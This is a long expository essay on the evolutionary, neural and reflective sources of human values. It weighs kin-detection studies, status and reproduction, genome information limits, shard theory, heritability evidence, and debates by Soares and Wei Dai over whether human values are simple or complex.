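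The same survey asked people to rate how wrong certain acts were, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76, and sex between kibbutz classmates averaged 8.86, even though these children had spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings. Living together can't explain this difference by itself, so beliefs about who was family, and the associated taboo, probably had a large effect.

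### Relatedness, cues and beliefs

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose a more detailed mechanism. Nobody can observe relatedness directly, so they suggest that the brain estimates it from cues that were reliable for our ancestors. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child was not yet born when his older sibling was a newborn, so he has to rely on how long the two have lived together. The brain would combine these cues into a single estimate, which would affect both how much someone helps a sibling and how averse they are to sex with that sibling.

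Using questionnaires from more than 600 people, Lieberman and colleagues checked whether differences in these cues matched differences in feelings and behaviour. Among people who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped more and felt more disgust at the idea of sex. Older siblings could have had both cues, and for them the results on helping a younger sibling were:

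| Cue | Correlation with helping | After allowing for the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saw their mother caring for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Time living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

How long they had lived together adds almost nothing once the better cue is available, as we would expect if the brain used both cues to estimate the same quantity. A correlation of 0.32 is modest and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in helping.

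Lieberman and colleagues also found that the time two siblings had lived together predicted most of their feelings and behaviour better than their beliefs about whether they were related. This held even when people thought the other was a stepsibling or adopted. On this evidence, behaviour depends more on this cue than on relatedness, and learning that a sibling is unrelated does not remove the cue's effect.

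Families differ in many ways besides these cues, and the researchers could not ethically assign children to families at random. People who share a home for longer also know each other better. However, in a comparison of only 30 people, moral opposition to incest increased with time spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex but not of the same sex, which is evidence against a general effect of family closeness.

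Beliefs seemed to matter more in the experiments Fraley and Marks report in *Westermarck, Freud, and the Incest Taboo* (2010). They asked 74 students to rate the sexual attractiveness of strangers' faces, each preceded by a photograph shown for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Students who were shown their own opposite-sex parent gave an average rating of 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.56 for students who were shown someone else's parent. In a second experiment, people preferred faces that secretly included some of their own features. The effect reversed when people knew about the implied relationship. Fraley and Marks conclude that familiarity attracts and a conscious taboo prevents incest. But a photograph of a stranger lacks the cues present in childhood, so the experiments don't rule out the theory that those cues cause sexual aversion.

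The studies suggest that beliefs about kinship can create sexual reluctance more easily than they can remove it. Knowing that someone is a relative reduced attraction in Fraley and Marks's experiments, and probably did so among kibbutz siblings, but knowing that someone is not a relative had little apparent effect in the survey by Lieberman and colleagues. Shor cites an account of couples in Taiwan who grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time they were due to consummate their marriage. These marriages still produced fewer children, although the girls' mistreatment may explain part of this.

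Kin recognition is some of the best evidence for the heuristics reading, because a brain that estimates relatedness is tracking part of inclusive fitness itself, which is much closer to fitness than a liking for sugar is. But someone whose goal was to spread her genes would help her brother less after learning he was adopted. If she keeps helping him as much as before, she cares about him, and the estimate of relatedness only explains how she came to care.

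### Status and the number of children

The desire for status, which people pursue in many different ways, might also serve fitness. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies to test whether it does. They chose nonindustrial societies partly to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. Their measures of status were physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included the number of surviving children, the number of wives or affairs, and how many children died.

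Higher-status men had more reproductive success on average, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grew crops in gardens and 0.18 for farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 for herders, but this came from only 15 results and did not differ reliably from the others. The kind of status also made little difference. Most of the benefit came from having more partners and children rather than from keeping children alive. In a study described by UC Santa Barbara, the most important links between a man's status and his number of surviving children were a younger wife and more allies.

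This result suggests that a simple desire for status, together with the ability to learn what other people admire, could produce many different human pursuits. Young men practise hunting in one society, and acquire cattle or learn to make speeches in others. These activities have little in common except that they bring respect, which tended to lead to more children in the societies studied.

The relationship is weak, though. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success (0.19² = 0.036), so most of the difference between men had other causes. Among other primates, von Rueden and Jaeggi found a correlation of 0.80 between a male's rank and his mating success. The desire for status could still be an adaptation in humans, because a small advantage can spread an inherited trait over many generations. But the weak correlation makes it less likely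 that these men were choosing their activities mainly by how many children would result.

The link also varies between societies with similar ways of life. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, warriors had more surviving children than other men, but among the Waorani they did not. Waorani men may have fought to protect themselves or to avenge relatives. If they fought for status, they did so even though it did not bring them more children.

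In industrial societies, wealthier men have slightly more children, mostly because poorer men are more often childless. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also note that where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, pursuing status can be a reason to have fewer. A couple who delay having children for their careers may mean to give those children a better life. But if they wait until it is too late, they have given up descendants for status. Someone who wanted status only as a means to having descendants would not knowingly do that.

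### Morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation

Moral values seem harder to derive from fitness, since they often require people to give things up for others. Curry (2004) argues in *Morality as Natural History* that moral values evolved because they solve recurrent problems of cooperation. He distinguishes four kinds of cooperation: helping kin, coordinating for mutual advantage, exchanging favours, and settling conflicts. Animals solve versions of these problems too, for example by hunting in teams or punishing cheats.

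Respect for property shows how a moral value can solve such a problem. Suppose two people find a fruit tree worth 4 units of food, and the loser of a fight over it would end up 10 units worse off. If they are equally strong, each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3 from fighting. If both accept that whoever arrived first keeps the tree, and each arrives first half the time, each averages 2. People who feel that taking someone else's tree is wrong can therefore do better than people who fight over every tree, provided their neighbours feel the same.

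Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested a later version of the theory in 2019, using written descriptions of 60 societies. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, bravery, and respecting property. They found 962, of which 961 were favourable. This is strong evidence that people in very different societies approve of these behaviours, but it does not show that all of morality is about cooperation, because the researchers searched for the behaviours their theory predicted. A list of moral rules collected without the theory in mind might include many about food, burial or the treatment of animals.

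If Curry is right, a few problems of cooperation explain a long and varied list of moral values. The heuristics view requires a simple origin of this kind. But Curry does not conclude that people are moral in order to spread their genes. He follows David Hume, who thought that people's goals come from their desires and that they use reason to work out how to achieve them. Curry defines a value as the goal that an adaptation attempts to achieve, so on his account a person can want the common good itself. He adds that genes selected for promoting their own replication will sometimes make people selfless.

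A traveller who tips in a restaurant she will never visit again illustrates the difference between why a habit evolved and why a person acts on it. The habit of returning favours may have evolved because the people who received them could usually repay them or tell others. She knows this waiter probably won't do either, but she tips him because he served her well. She may also worry about what her companions think, so tipping when she eats alone is a better test.

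### Do some people come close to maximising fitness?

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people regularly trade fitness for other things, such as art and fine food. He adds that people care about their children without caring very much that the children have genomes, and he expects few people would want to be replaced by something that maximised their fitness. He accepts that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since natural selection should already have produced it.

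That last point may have been true of our ancestors but is doubtful today. Where food and medicine are plentiful, a somewhat stronger wish for a third child could raise a person's fitness considerably. Selection has had only a few generations to favour such a wish since contraception became common.

A commenter called TurnTrout objects that inclusive fitness is not defined well enough to support the claim about genomes. All of our ancestors' children carried genomes, so the history of selection fits "make copies of your genes" and "make copies of the information that makes you up" equally well. Someone who would love a child without a genome might still be pursuing the second goal. The objection to that example is reasonable, but it does little to explain small families, which produce fewer copies under either definition.

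Others reply that humans came close to maximising fitness in the conditions they evolved in. Biologists have long modelled animals as though they maximised fitness, and these models often predict how animals look for food or choose mates. Such a model can be accurate even if the animal only wants food and mates, as long as its environment stays the same. People today seem to want much the same things as people in foraging societies, including food, friends, respect and children, even though pursuing them now has different effects.

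Human behaviour could once have tracked fitness without anyone aiming at it. For the same reason, the spread of humans across the planet is weak evidence that people aim at fitness. People who grow more food and cure diseases because they don't want their children to die will also leave more descendants. If humans settled other planets, their genes could become far more numerous, but the settlers might be looking for adventure, safety or land.

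A few individuals may still come close to having fitness as a goal. A man who donated sperm to every clinic that would accept him, and kept looking for more, would be changing his behaviour to suit new opportunities. Another commenter on Soares's post, Alex Flint, suggests how someone might become like this. He thinks many young people wrongly believe that they ultimately value money, then spend their lives acting on this belief until it becomes closer to true. Someone who decided that the purpose of life was to spread his genes might change in the same way. He would pass the correction test as a fitness maximiser, but he would have got the goal from a theory about himself, and most people have never adopted that goal.

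### Did abundance make human values complex?

David Manheim argues that human values used to be fairly simple and became complex only once people could easily satisfy their basic needs. In his account, our ancestors wanted food, sex and success in fights over resources. Almost everyone wants more food when it is scarce, but once it is plentiful, people start to care about particular flavours and their preferences diverge. Similarly, he thinks that as protecting family and friends became easier, people began to disagree about what they owed to strangers and animals. Much of the remaining variety in values would then be noise, because basic needs no longer lead everyone to want the same things.

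The hungry-thirsty agent of Singh and colleagues makes this more plausible, since the best reward function for the agent included an odd preference for a state it was hardly ever in. If our ancestors rarely had enough of everything, selection may have had little effect on what people want when they do have enough.

One objection is that once people have met their basic needs, they mostly pursue status, a desire as basic as the desire for food but harder to satisfy, since people can't all be the best tennis player the way they can all have enough to eat. On this view, tennis, video games and scientific research are different ways of getting one simple thing. Manheim replies that status doesn't explain tastes in food or sex, and that which activities bring status depends largely on accidents of history. His critic accepts the second point but doesn't count it as complexity in people's values,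 because people still value status and history affects only how they get it.

They also disagree about whether status has to be scarce. Manheim suggests that people can create enough small contests, such as the one to be the best left-handed pitcher in a minor league, for many of them to do well. His critic answers that these contests also have losers, so adding more of them doesn't produce an overall gain. There would be a gain only if people cared more about the contests they win than other people care about losing them, which may well be true of hobbies.

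Evidence from small-scale societies counts against part of Manheim's account. People in the 33 societies that von Rueden and Jaeggi studied, some of whom were foragers, had several ways to gain status. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse found a wide range of moral values in societies without modern abundance. Abundance therefore probably did not create most human values, though it may have given people more ways to act on them and more reasons to disagree.

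The objection about status is stronger, because status could explain much of what people do in public. It supports the idea that people have a simple objective, but that objective is status rather than fitness, and people keep pursuing status even when doing so leaves them with fewer descendants. Status also doesn't easily explain what people do when they expect nobody to find out. For example, someone who plays the piano alone, and would be embarrassed if a neighbour overheard, seems to play for the music.

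## What genes, brains and learning each contribute to human values

The piano is about three centuries old, too recent for natural selection to have built a love of it into anyone's genes. A woman who plays alone in the evenings has a brain her genes helped build, but she also needed a piano, lessons and music she happened to hear. Researchers disagree about how much of an adult's values comes from each source, but they can calculate how much information the genes could supply.

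### How much a genome can hold

Human DNA is a sequence of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position has one of four possible pairs, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

One copy of the human genome contains slightly more data than a compact disc holds. A person has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little. Much of the sequence is also repetitive, so a compressed file would be smaller.

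Only a fraction of the information in the genome can concern motivation. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, points out in his *Book review* of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain* that only 25,000 genes have to build the entire brain and body. If the protein-coding part of each gene is about 1,500 base pairs long, and each base pair holds 2 bits, these parts together contain 25,000 × 1,500 × 2 = 75 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. The DNA that controls when and where genes are active adds to this, but much of the total concerns livers, bones and the ordinary running of cells.

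The genome is too small to list the brain's connections individually. A common estimate is that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the whole genome has only one bit for every 16,000 of them. Genes must mostly provide general rules for growing connections and for changing them with experience.

But 9 megabytes can hold about 1.5 million words of plain text. Frankena's whole list of values, with an explanation of each, would fit in a hundredth of that. The genome is therefore too small to record everything an adult cares about, down to each friend and tune, but its size doesn't rule out hundreds of innate values.

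### How large the innate reward system may be

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, a division that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes for general readers. The learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained neural network and changes with experience. The steering subsystem, which Byrnes locates in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. He believes the other 96 per cent of human brain volume contains essentially no innate rules about what an animal should do in particular situations.

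He compares these innate rules to the parts of a company's tax software that handle particular states' requirements. For example, when an animal is about to starve, the hypothalamus lowers its sex drive, raises its tolerance of pain and makes eating more rewarding. An animal could hardly learn this rule from experience, because starvation would kill it.

The hypothalamus takes up only 0.3 per cent of the brain, but its structure suggests that it contains many rules. Larry Swanson and colleagues divided it into 65 regions on each side and concluded that 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between regions exist. Its cells also communicate using many neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals in the brain. Injecting one of these into an animal's brain can make the animal eat, while injecting others can make it crave salt or start behaving like a mother.

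Byrnes estimates, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete outline of the human hypothalamus in pseudocode (a program written for people to read) would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. At 40 characters a line, 3,000 lines would take up 120 kilobytes, about 1/6,500 the size of the genome. Pseudocode omits detail, since a line such as "emit hunger sensation" doesn't specify how to produce the sensation. But many of the lines would have little to do with values, because the hypothalamus also controls fever and how much water the kidneys retain.

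*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also attributes a figure of thousands of lines to Byrnes, but applies it to a steering system in the brainstem, while his estimate was for the hypothalamus. The lower figures in this debate come from other people and measure something else. According to a viewer's summary of one argument in the recorded lecture *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)*, the genome is small, so whatever generates human values and can't be learned from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors. This may be consistent with Byrnes's estimate, since a hundred fuzzy face detectors would fill 3,000 lines if each took 30 lines of pseudocode.

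On either estimate, there are many innate rewards, and the number of one's descendants is not among them, as we expected from the economic models. This counts against any version of the heuristics reading in which a brain starts with one goal and works out its other values from it, but it is consistent with the version in which natural selection produced the innate rewards as heuristics for fitness.

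### Why a short reward function can produce long values

The viewer of the lecture also asked whether a small innate core contradicts the claim that human values are complex. It would if nothing else added information to those values. The bottleneck essay argues similarly that evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels, so values are easier to infer from a limited number of examples. A reply objects that the length of the reward function is a poor limit on the length of the values a mind learns from it, because the mind also learns from long and very particular experience.

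Let V be a person's values, R her innate reward function, L her brain's learning procedure and E everything that has happened to her, including accidents in how her brain grew. Apart from a small overhead,

K(V) ≤ K(R) + K(L) + K(E)

The genome limits the first two terms on the right but not the third, which may be very large. A girl who hears 20,000 words a day until she is 20 hears 146 million words. If each word takes 10 bits, that is about 180 megabytes from speech alone, roughly twenty times as much as the protein-coding part of her genome holds. Sight and touch would add much more.

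Most of this doesn't affect her values, so the formula gives only an upper limit. The reply adds that any effective learning procedure strongly favors simple patterns and so discards a great deal. Its author doesn't think that human values are particularly simple or that they fill the brain's spare capacity.

Identical twins who grow up apart show that experience adds at least something to human values. If one twin grows up in Lima and the other in Seoul, they will have different favourite songs, comfort foods and friends. Their shared genes can't explain these differences. Someone who thinks values are simple could answer that both twins value the same things, such as familiar food and good company, and have only learned to find them in different places. This is plausible for food but less plausible for friends, because the twin in Lima would probably refuse to exchange her oldest friend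 for a stranger whose company she would enjoy just as much. She cares about that particular person, whom no innate reward could have specified.

### Simulating evolution as a short description

With unlimited computing power, a person could in principle describe human values with a very short program. Starting from the laws of physics and an early state of the Earth, the program would simulate the planet until people evolved, then read off what they wanted. It would not need a separate description of people's experiences, because the simulation would produce those too. The reply accepts this and says that a few bits would be enough with infinite computing power.

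The program may need more information if some physical events are random, because running it again would produce a different history, perhaps one without any people. It would need either a record of the random events that led to us or a way to pick out our history from all the possible ones. Picking out one of 2ⁿ equally likely histories takes n bits, and nobody knows how large n would have to be.

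In any case, nobody could run the program. If the simulation took 10⁵⁰ steps, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years, while the universe is less than 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. By contrast, a short program can reproduce AlphaZero's evaluations in practice because its programmers have enough computing power to repeat the training. A useful measure of the complexity of values therefore has to include the amount of computation needed to produce them as well as the length of the program.

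The result also depends on how the measure counts running time. A well-known measure proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the running time adds one bit. A simulation of 10⁵⁰ steps would add only about 166 bits (log₂ 10⁵⁰) and would still count as a short description. Setting a firm limit on running time avoids this problem, because any program within the limit would have to start from results that evolution and history have already produced, such as a human genome and a library, and these take a lot of space.

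### Shard theory

The learned-ends reading needs an account of how crude rewards turn into values like a love of music or a concern for justice. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one called shard theory. (Turner is TurnTrout, the commenter who objected to Soares's claim about genomes.) They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, and that innate reward circuits then strengthen whatever was active shortly before the reward.

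Suppose a small child hits a piano key, and her grandfather laughs and hugs her. The hug is innately rewarding, and it strengthens the link between seeing the piano and pressing the keys. After many such occasions, the sight of a piano is enough to make her want to play. When she is older and can imagine the future, the thought of playing a piece well leads her to practise it. Pope and Turner call each of these influences on her decisions a shard. A shard becomes active in certain situations and pushes her towards certain outcomes, but Turner compares most shards to a thermostat rather than to a small person with plans.

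She may still play long after her grandfather has died. She might slowly lose interest if playing never brought any kind of reward again, but she doesn't play to get the reward, just as she doesn't eat chocolate for the calories.

Shard theory is a version of the learned-ends reading, though its wording resembles the heuristics reading. Pope and Turner describe human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics", or shards, but they do not claim that these heuristics serve some further goal of the person who has them. Innate rewards produced the shards, and the shards are what the person cares about.

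In the essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner observes that a person learns abstract concepts such as death during her life, and that they end up in no predictable place in her brain. Her genes therefore can't contain instructions to find the concept of death and attach fear to it. Turner concludes that the genome probably specifies only fairly simple machinery, such as the brain's general layout and its systems for learning.

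Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and in his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he tries to explain how compassion, spite and a sense of justice could develop despite it. Genes can produce innate responses to things that everyone's senses detect in much the same way, such as sugar on the tongue. A baby could innately tend to look at faces and find friendly touch rewarding, and then learn that the faces belong to people.

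Turner also asks why people don't want to wirehead, which means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly. If reward were the underlying objective, wireheading would be the ideal way to achieve it, yet many people find the idea repellent. This fits shard theory, in which a shard formed around playing the piano favours futures with piano playing, and a wireheaded person wouldn't play. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because few people have ever been offered wireheading, and some drugs that act on the same circuits are hard to give up.

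### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a larger role in shaping values. In his account, human values are mostly concepts that people learn through language, such as honesty or freedom. The cortex learns them roughly as a language model does, by predicting what it will hear and see. Each concept acquires good or bad associations, partly from a person's own rewards and partly from how the people around her talk. She then acts on the concept by imitating behaviour that others approve of, or by reminding herself of it when she plans.

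In this account, innate drives matter less once people have satisfied them. A starving person thinks mostly about food, but someone with a full refrigerator gets few strong signals from her innate rewards. She still has to choose what to do, so she takes her goals from the concepts she has learned. Manheim made a similar argument about abundance, but he treated much of the resulting variety as noise, while Millidge treats it as human values.

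Millidge uses his account to explain why people often change their values after reading a book or joining a new community, and why they contradict themselves and act against the values they profess. He calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. These patterns are good evidence that people can acquire values through language. They don't show that people acquire most of their values that way, since a religious convert still loves her children and dislikes pain.

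Another reply to Millidge is that there is no reason to give words a special place among concepts. A toddler cares about her mother before she can say much, and many animals defend their young without any language. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* avoids this problem by defining values more broadly, as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. These representations can include the smell of a house or the memory of a face as well as words.

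People with psychopathic traits are a more serious difficulty. Some of them grow up in ordinary families and can explain what honour or kindness requires, but they don't find it motivating. They have learned the concept but apparently lack something else, which is probably at least partly innate. If Millidge replies that they learned the concept without the usual good associations, he needs to explain why their siblings formed those associations in the same culture.

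Both accounts fit the learned-ends reading, since Byrnes also expects rewards to become goals mostly through experience. They differ in how they explain the similarities between people. If the innate social instincts are rich, people everywhere should care about roughly the same things, and a child from any culture should develop compassion. If people get most of their values from culture, those values could vary much more between cultures. The near-universal approval of seven kinds of cooperation in Curry's 60 societies fits Byrnes's account better, although societies also face similar problems, and each might have arrived at similar rules by trial and error.

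### The case from behaviour genetics

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory attributes far too much to learning. He considers it a new version of the blank slate, the idea that upbringing and culture determine nearly everything about the mind. His main evidence is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

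Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Suppose identical twins have a correlation of 0.5 in how much they value tradition, and fraternal twins have a correlation of 0.3. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The shared home then accounts for 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 of the variation, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 0.5. This calculation assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

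Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on twins, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually had little effect. Another analysis of 134 studies found a heritability of about 0.4 for the five main personality traits. Miller regards these traits as closely related to values, since outgoing people value company more and anxious people value safety more. He also reports that political, religious and moral attitudes are mildly to moderately heritable.

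He adds that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it is lower in childhood and above 0.7 in adulthood. He argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, genetic influence should fade as people grow up.

### What heritability does not show

These results show that genes influence values, which Pope and Turner don't deny. One of Miller's readers, who agrees with him that human values are largely genetic, objects that heritability can't support that conclusion. Heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people, but the disagreement is about how any one person's values develop.

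The number of fingers on a hand has very low heritability, because nearly everyone has five and most exceptions come from accidents. Yet genes cause hands to develop five fingers. Love for one's children could similarly be innate and almost universal, and so have low heritability. Heritability can therefore be low for the innate motivations that matter most to Miller's case.

Heritability can also be high for values that people learn. Opinions about income tax may be heritable even though no gene could specify them, because genes affect how anxious or trusting a person is, and those traits affect which arguments the person finds convincing. In shard theory, if one child gets a stronger reward from novelty than her sister does, the two will form different shards from similar experiences. These indirect effects could also explain why heritability rises with age. As children grow up, they choose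 more of their own friends and books, so a slight innate preference has more opportunity to affect what they learn.

The small effect of the family is harder to reconcile with Millidge's account, since parents teach their children many of the concepts he has in mind. But twins in a study usually live in the same country and century, so whatever the whole country teaches its children will not appear as a difference between families. For example, almost every child in a Korean town learns Korean, so a twin study there would find almost no variation in native language, even though the children learned it entirely from other people.

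Heritability also doesn't measure how much information the genes supply. Suppose that genes affected values only by setting the strength of five innate rewards, each at one of ten levels. Recording one person's settings would take about 17 bits (5 × log₂ 10), yet all of people's values could still be strongly heritable. This is compatible with the finding that a typical trait depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, because thousands of variants could jointly adjust one setting, just as they jointly affect height.

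### How precisely genes can aim a motive

Miller has a better argument against Turner's claim about concepts. He points out that genetic variants produce slightly different brains and the variants whose brains work better spread, so genes never have to find anything in an adult brain. Genes build hands and retinas even though nobody understands in detail how, and Miller sees no reason why a fear of death should be different. Animals of many species reliably recognise their own predators, prey, mates and offspring.

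Turner agrees that selection can favour brains with certain developmental tendencies, such as a tendency to care more about one's own group. But he denies that genes can specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. A reader who defended him compared the fear of death with blinking. Babies blink from birth, so genes can evidently build that circuit without much help, but children have to learn what death is before they can fear it.

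Turner also imagines frogs that learn to predict a dangerous undercurrent with no distinctive look or sound. Selection might be unable to make them fear the undercurrent itself, but it could still make them fear something they can sense, such as the kind of water where these undercurrents occur. An observer would see cautious frogs and might not notice that their fear was less precise than it could have been. The success of animals in general therefore doesn't show how precisely genes can specify motives.

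If Miller is right, many adult values are specific adaptations that experience mainly triggers or adjusts. That would favour the ends reading over the learned-ends reading, provided people value these things for their own sake. But it would also make it easier to see each value as a heuristic for fitness that selection produced, so it wouldn't help us choose between the ends reading and the heuristics reading.

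Lieberman and colleagues found a link between seeing one's mother care for a newborn and later helping that sibling, which is better evidence for his view than heritability is. An innate response to this sight seems to require the concepts of "my mother" and "caring for", and a child has to learn who her mother is. Genes might instead produce the response from simpler cues, such as a familiar voice close to a crying baby. Or the child might just learn, as any attentive person would, that the baby her mother is nursing belongs to the family. The questionnaires can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each possibility predicts that she will help.

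## What people endorse when they reflect on their values

Whatever caused a girl to help her baby brother, she can later read about that cause and decide what she thinks of it. She may be glad that she cares about him so much, or she may decide that she favours her family too heavily. Her verdict, like the result of the correction test, is evidence about her ends, but it is imperfect because people often misjudge themselves and may answer differently when the question is reworded.

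### Soares's offer

Nate Soares argues that humans are not fitness maximisers. He asks his readers to imagine an offer to kill them now and turn their atoms into an entity that would maximise the inclusive fitness of their genes as well as those atoms possibly could. Someone who cared only about fitness should accept, because they could never do nearly as well themselves. Soares expects his readers to find the offer abhorrent.

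Soares's offer is a better test of whether people want fitness than contraception or sperm donation, because he presents the option directly and guarantees the result. Someone who wanted fitness but refused the offer would be getting a very easy choice wrong.

Someone might refuse to die and be replaced only because she is afraid of dying. Soares says that he would accept death if the replacement pursued what he would want after much more thought, though partly because he expects that it would soon bring him back. He also describes a milder offer in which nobody dies. A surgeon will remove your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery and install a reasoning module that is better at what this enjoyment did for your ancestors, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential partners will find you dull, the surgeon will make you more attractive to compensate.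 Soares would refuse this too. He asks readers to notice whether their objections have anything to do with how many descendants they would have.

But a person could refuse both offers and still have a single, simple end. Someone who wanted only pleasure would refuse the first because they would feel none after dying, and the second because it would remove a source of pleasure. Someone who wanted only to stay alive would also refuse the first. These refusals are good evidence that people do not endorse fitness as their end, but they do not show that people have many ends.

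Frankena's list is more direct evidence for many ends. It has eighteen entries, some of which name several goods. These include knowledge, beauty, freedom, strength, contentment, virtue, harmony in one's life, power, self-expression, and peace and security. The list ends with "etc." and does not mention the number of one's descendants. However, it covers what people seem to value before close questioning. Some entries overlap, such as beauty and aesthetic experience, and after enough thought, a person might decide that she wants adventure only because it is exciting.

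### Wei Dai's challenge

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why natural selection gave people many separate motives, but in 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that a motive is not necessarily a value. He considered the view that a person's actual values are those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her general principles no longer conflict with her judgements about particular cases. On that view, much of what she now seems to value could be "mere behavior" that she would discard. Her evolutionary history would then explain her complicated behaviour without showing that her values are complicated.

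A critic asked Dai whether he would discard boredom, or sympathy for other people. Dai replied that he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. He did feel some aversion to a future in which everyone could happily enjoy the same thing over and over, because such a life seemed too easy. When he asked himself why that mattered, the only reason he could find was that he probably wanted to show others that he likes a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that. The longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it also became why he would keep it.

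Dai's answer depends on where he puts the burden of proof. He thinks of reflection as building preferences out of intuitions, so he needs a reason to include each candidate. Most people start from what they already care about and want a reason to give something up. Dai's procedure makes it hard to keep ends of any kind. If someone asks why friendship matters, she can name something it leads to, which makes friendship a means, or she can say that it just matters. She has the same two options for pleasure, so if she required a further reason for everything, she would have no ends left, simple or complex.

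Dai argued that the evolutionary origin of human values does not prove them complex, but he did not claim that they are simple. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), he had also argued that complex values might matter less than simple ones that scale up with resources.

### Are simple values improbable?

One critic replied to Dai that simple human values would be a remarkable coincidence, which nobody should expect without strong evidence. Complicated value systems vastly outnumber simple ones, and the human brain is untidy throughout, with no separate component that holds a few abstract goals and controls everything else. The critic compared simple human values to air molecules gathering by chance in one corner of a room and lining up on a regular grid.

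Dai answered that some of the brain's complexity clearly has nothing to do with values. A man with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling much more easily than others, but neither fact shows what these people want on reflection. The critic therefore still has to argue that much of the complexity is relevant to values. Another participant asked why we should assume that simplicity is rare, since a lot of mathematics is simple.

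The comparison with air works only if reflection resembles a random draw from all possible values. Molecules in liquid water also move randomly, but they form a regular lattice when the water freezes because the cold favours that arrangement. Reflection may favour order too. Someone who notices that she gives to a dog charity but not a pig charity may look for a principle that covers both, and each principle she adopts replaces several separate judgements. But people also reject principles when they dislike the consequences, so reflection may stop well before it reaches a single goal.

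### Values that defend themselves

Another reply is that when people reflect on their values, they judge possible changes by the values they already have, which favors keeping many of them. Suppose a mother could take a pill that would end her love for her children and leave her with only a general wish for people to be happy. She would probably refuse, because her love for her children is one of the values she would use to decide. A desire for varied experiences would similarly give someone a reason to keep that desire.

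One objection is that people protect their beliefs as well as their values, and that this is no reason to keep a belief. A man who believes in a conspiracy may take every piece of evidence against it as the conspirators' work, which makes his belief durable but no more likely to be true. This objection is good if values are beliefs about some independent moral fact, but it is much weaker if we only want to know what the mother would endorse, because her refusal of the pill is part of the answer.

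When people guard their values against simplification, the values they end up with depend on where they start. Dai's first critic said he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his, so the two could end up with very different values. Dai agreed that people could diverge this way even by thinking alone, without altering their brains. He also doubted that reflective equilibrium is well defined or unique. If he is right, some people may endorse complex values on reflection and others simple ones.

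The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry about defining the right values as whatever a person would reach on reflection. Ordinary inquiry can be wrong about something outside it, as a map can be wrong about a coastline. But if the values a person reaches on reflection are right by definition, someone whose thinking drifts towards maximising the number of bricks has made no mistake. We should therefore give more weight to reflection that stays close to what a person now cares about and corrects errors she can recognise, such as a false belief about what a drug does.

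A later reader thought that people who reflect on their values mostly rank them and seldom discard them. He approves of writing his novel more than of reading funny websites, so he disapproves of the websites when they keep him from writing. After a good day's work, he has no objection to them. If he had removed his desire to read them because it often got in the way, he would have lost something he is happy to have in the evening. He added that people want to do things they like as well as things they approve of, and that reflection might simplify what they approve of without simplifying what they like.

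### Choices that hedonism leaves open

Even a person who decided that only pleasure matters would have many choices left. She would have to decide whether two identical brains having the same pleasant experience count once or twice. She would also need to say what counts as pleasure, since a computer could store its "pleasure" as a number, and it isn't obvious that multiplying this number by ten makes anything ten times better. If the universe is infinite, she would need a way to compare infinite totals of pleasure.

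She must also choose between total and average happiness. A world of twenty people, each with a happiness of 5, has more total happiness than a world of ten people at 8 (100 compared with 80), but a lower average. Utilitarians, who hold that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, disagree about which world is better.

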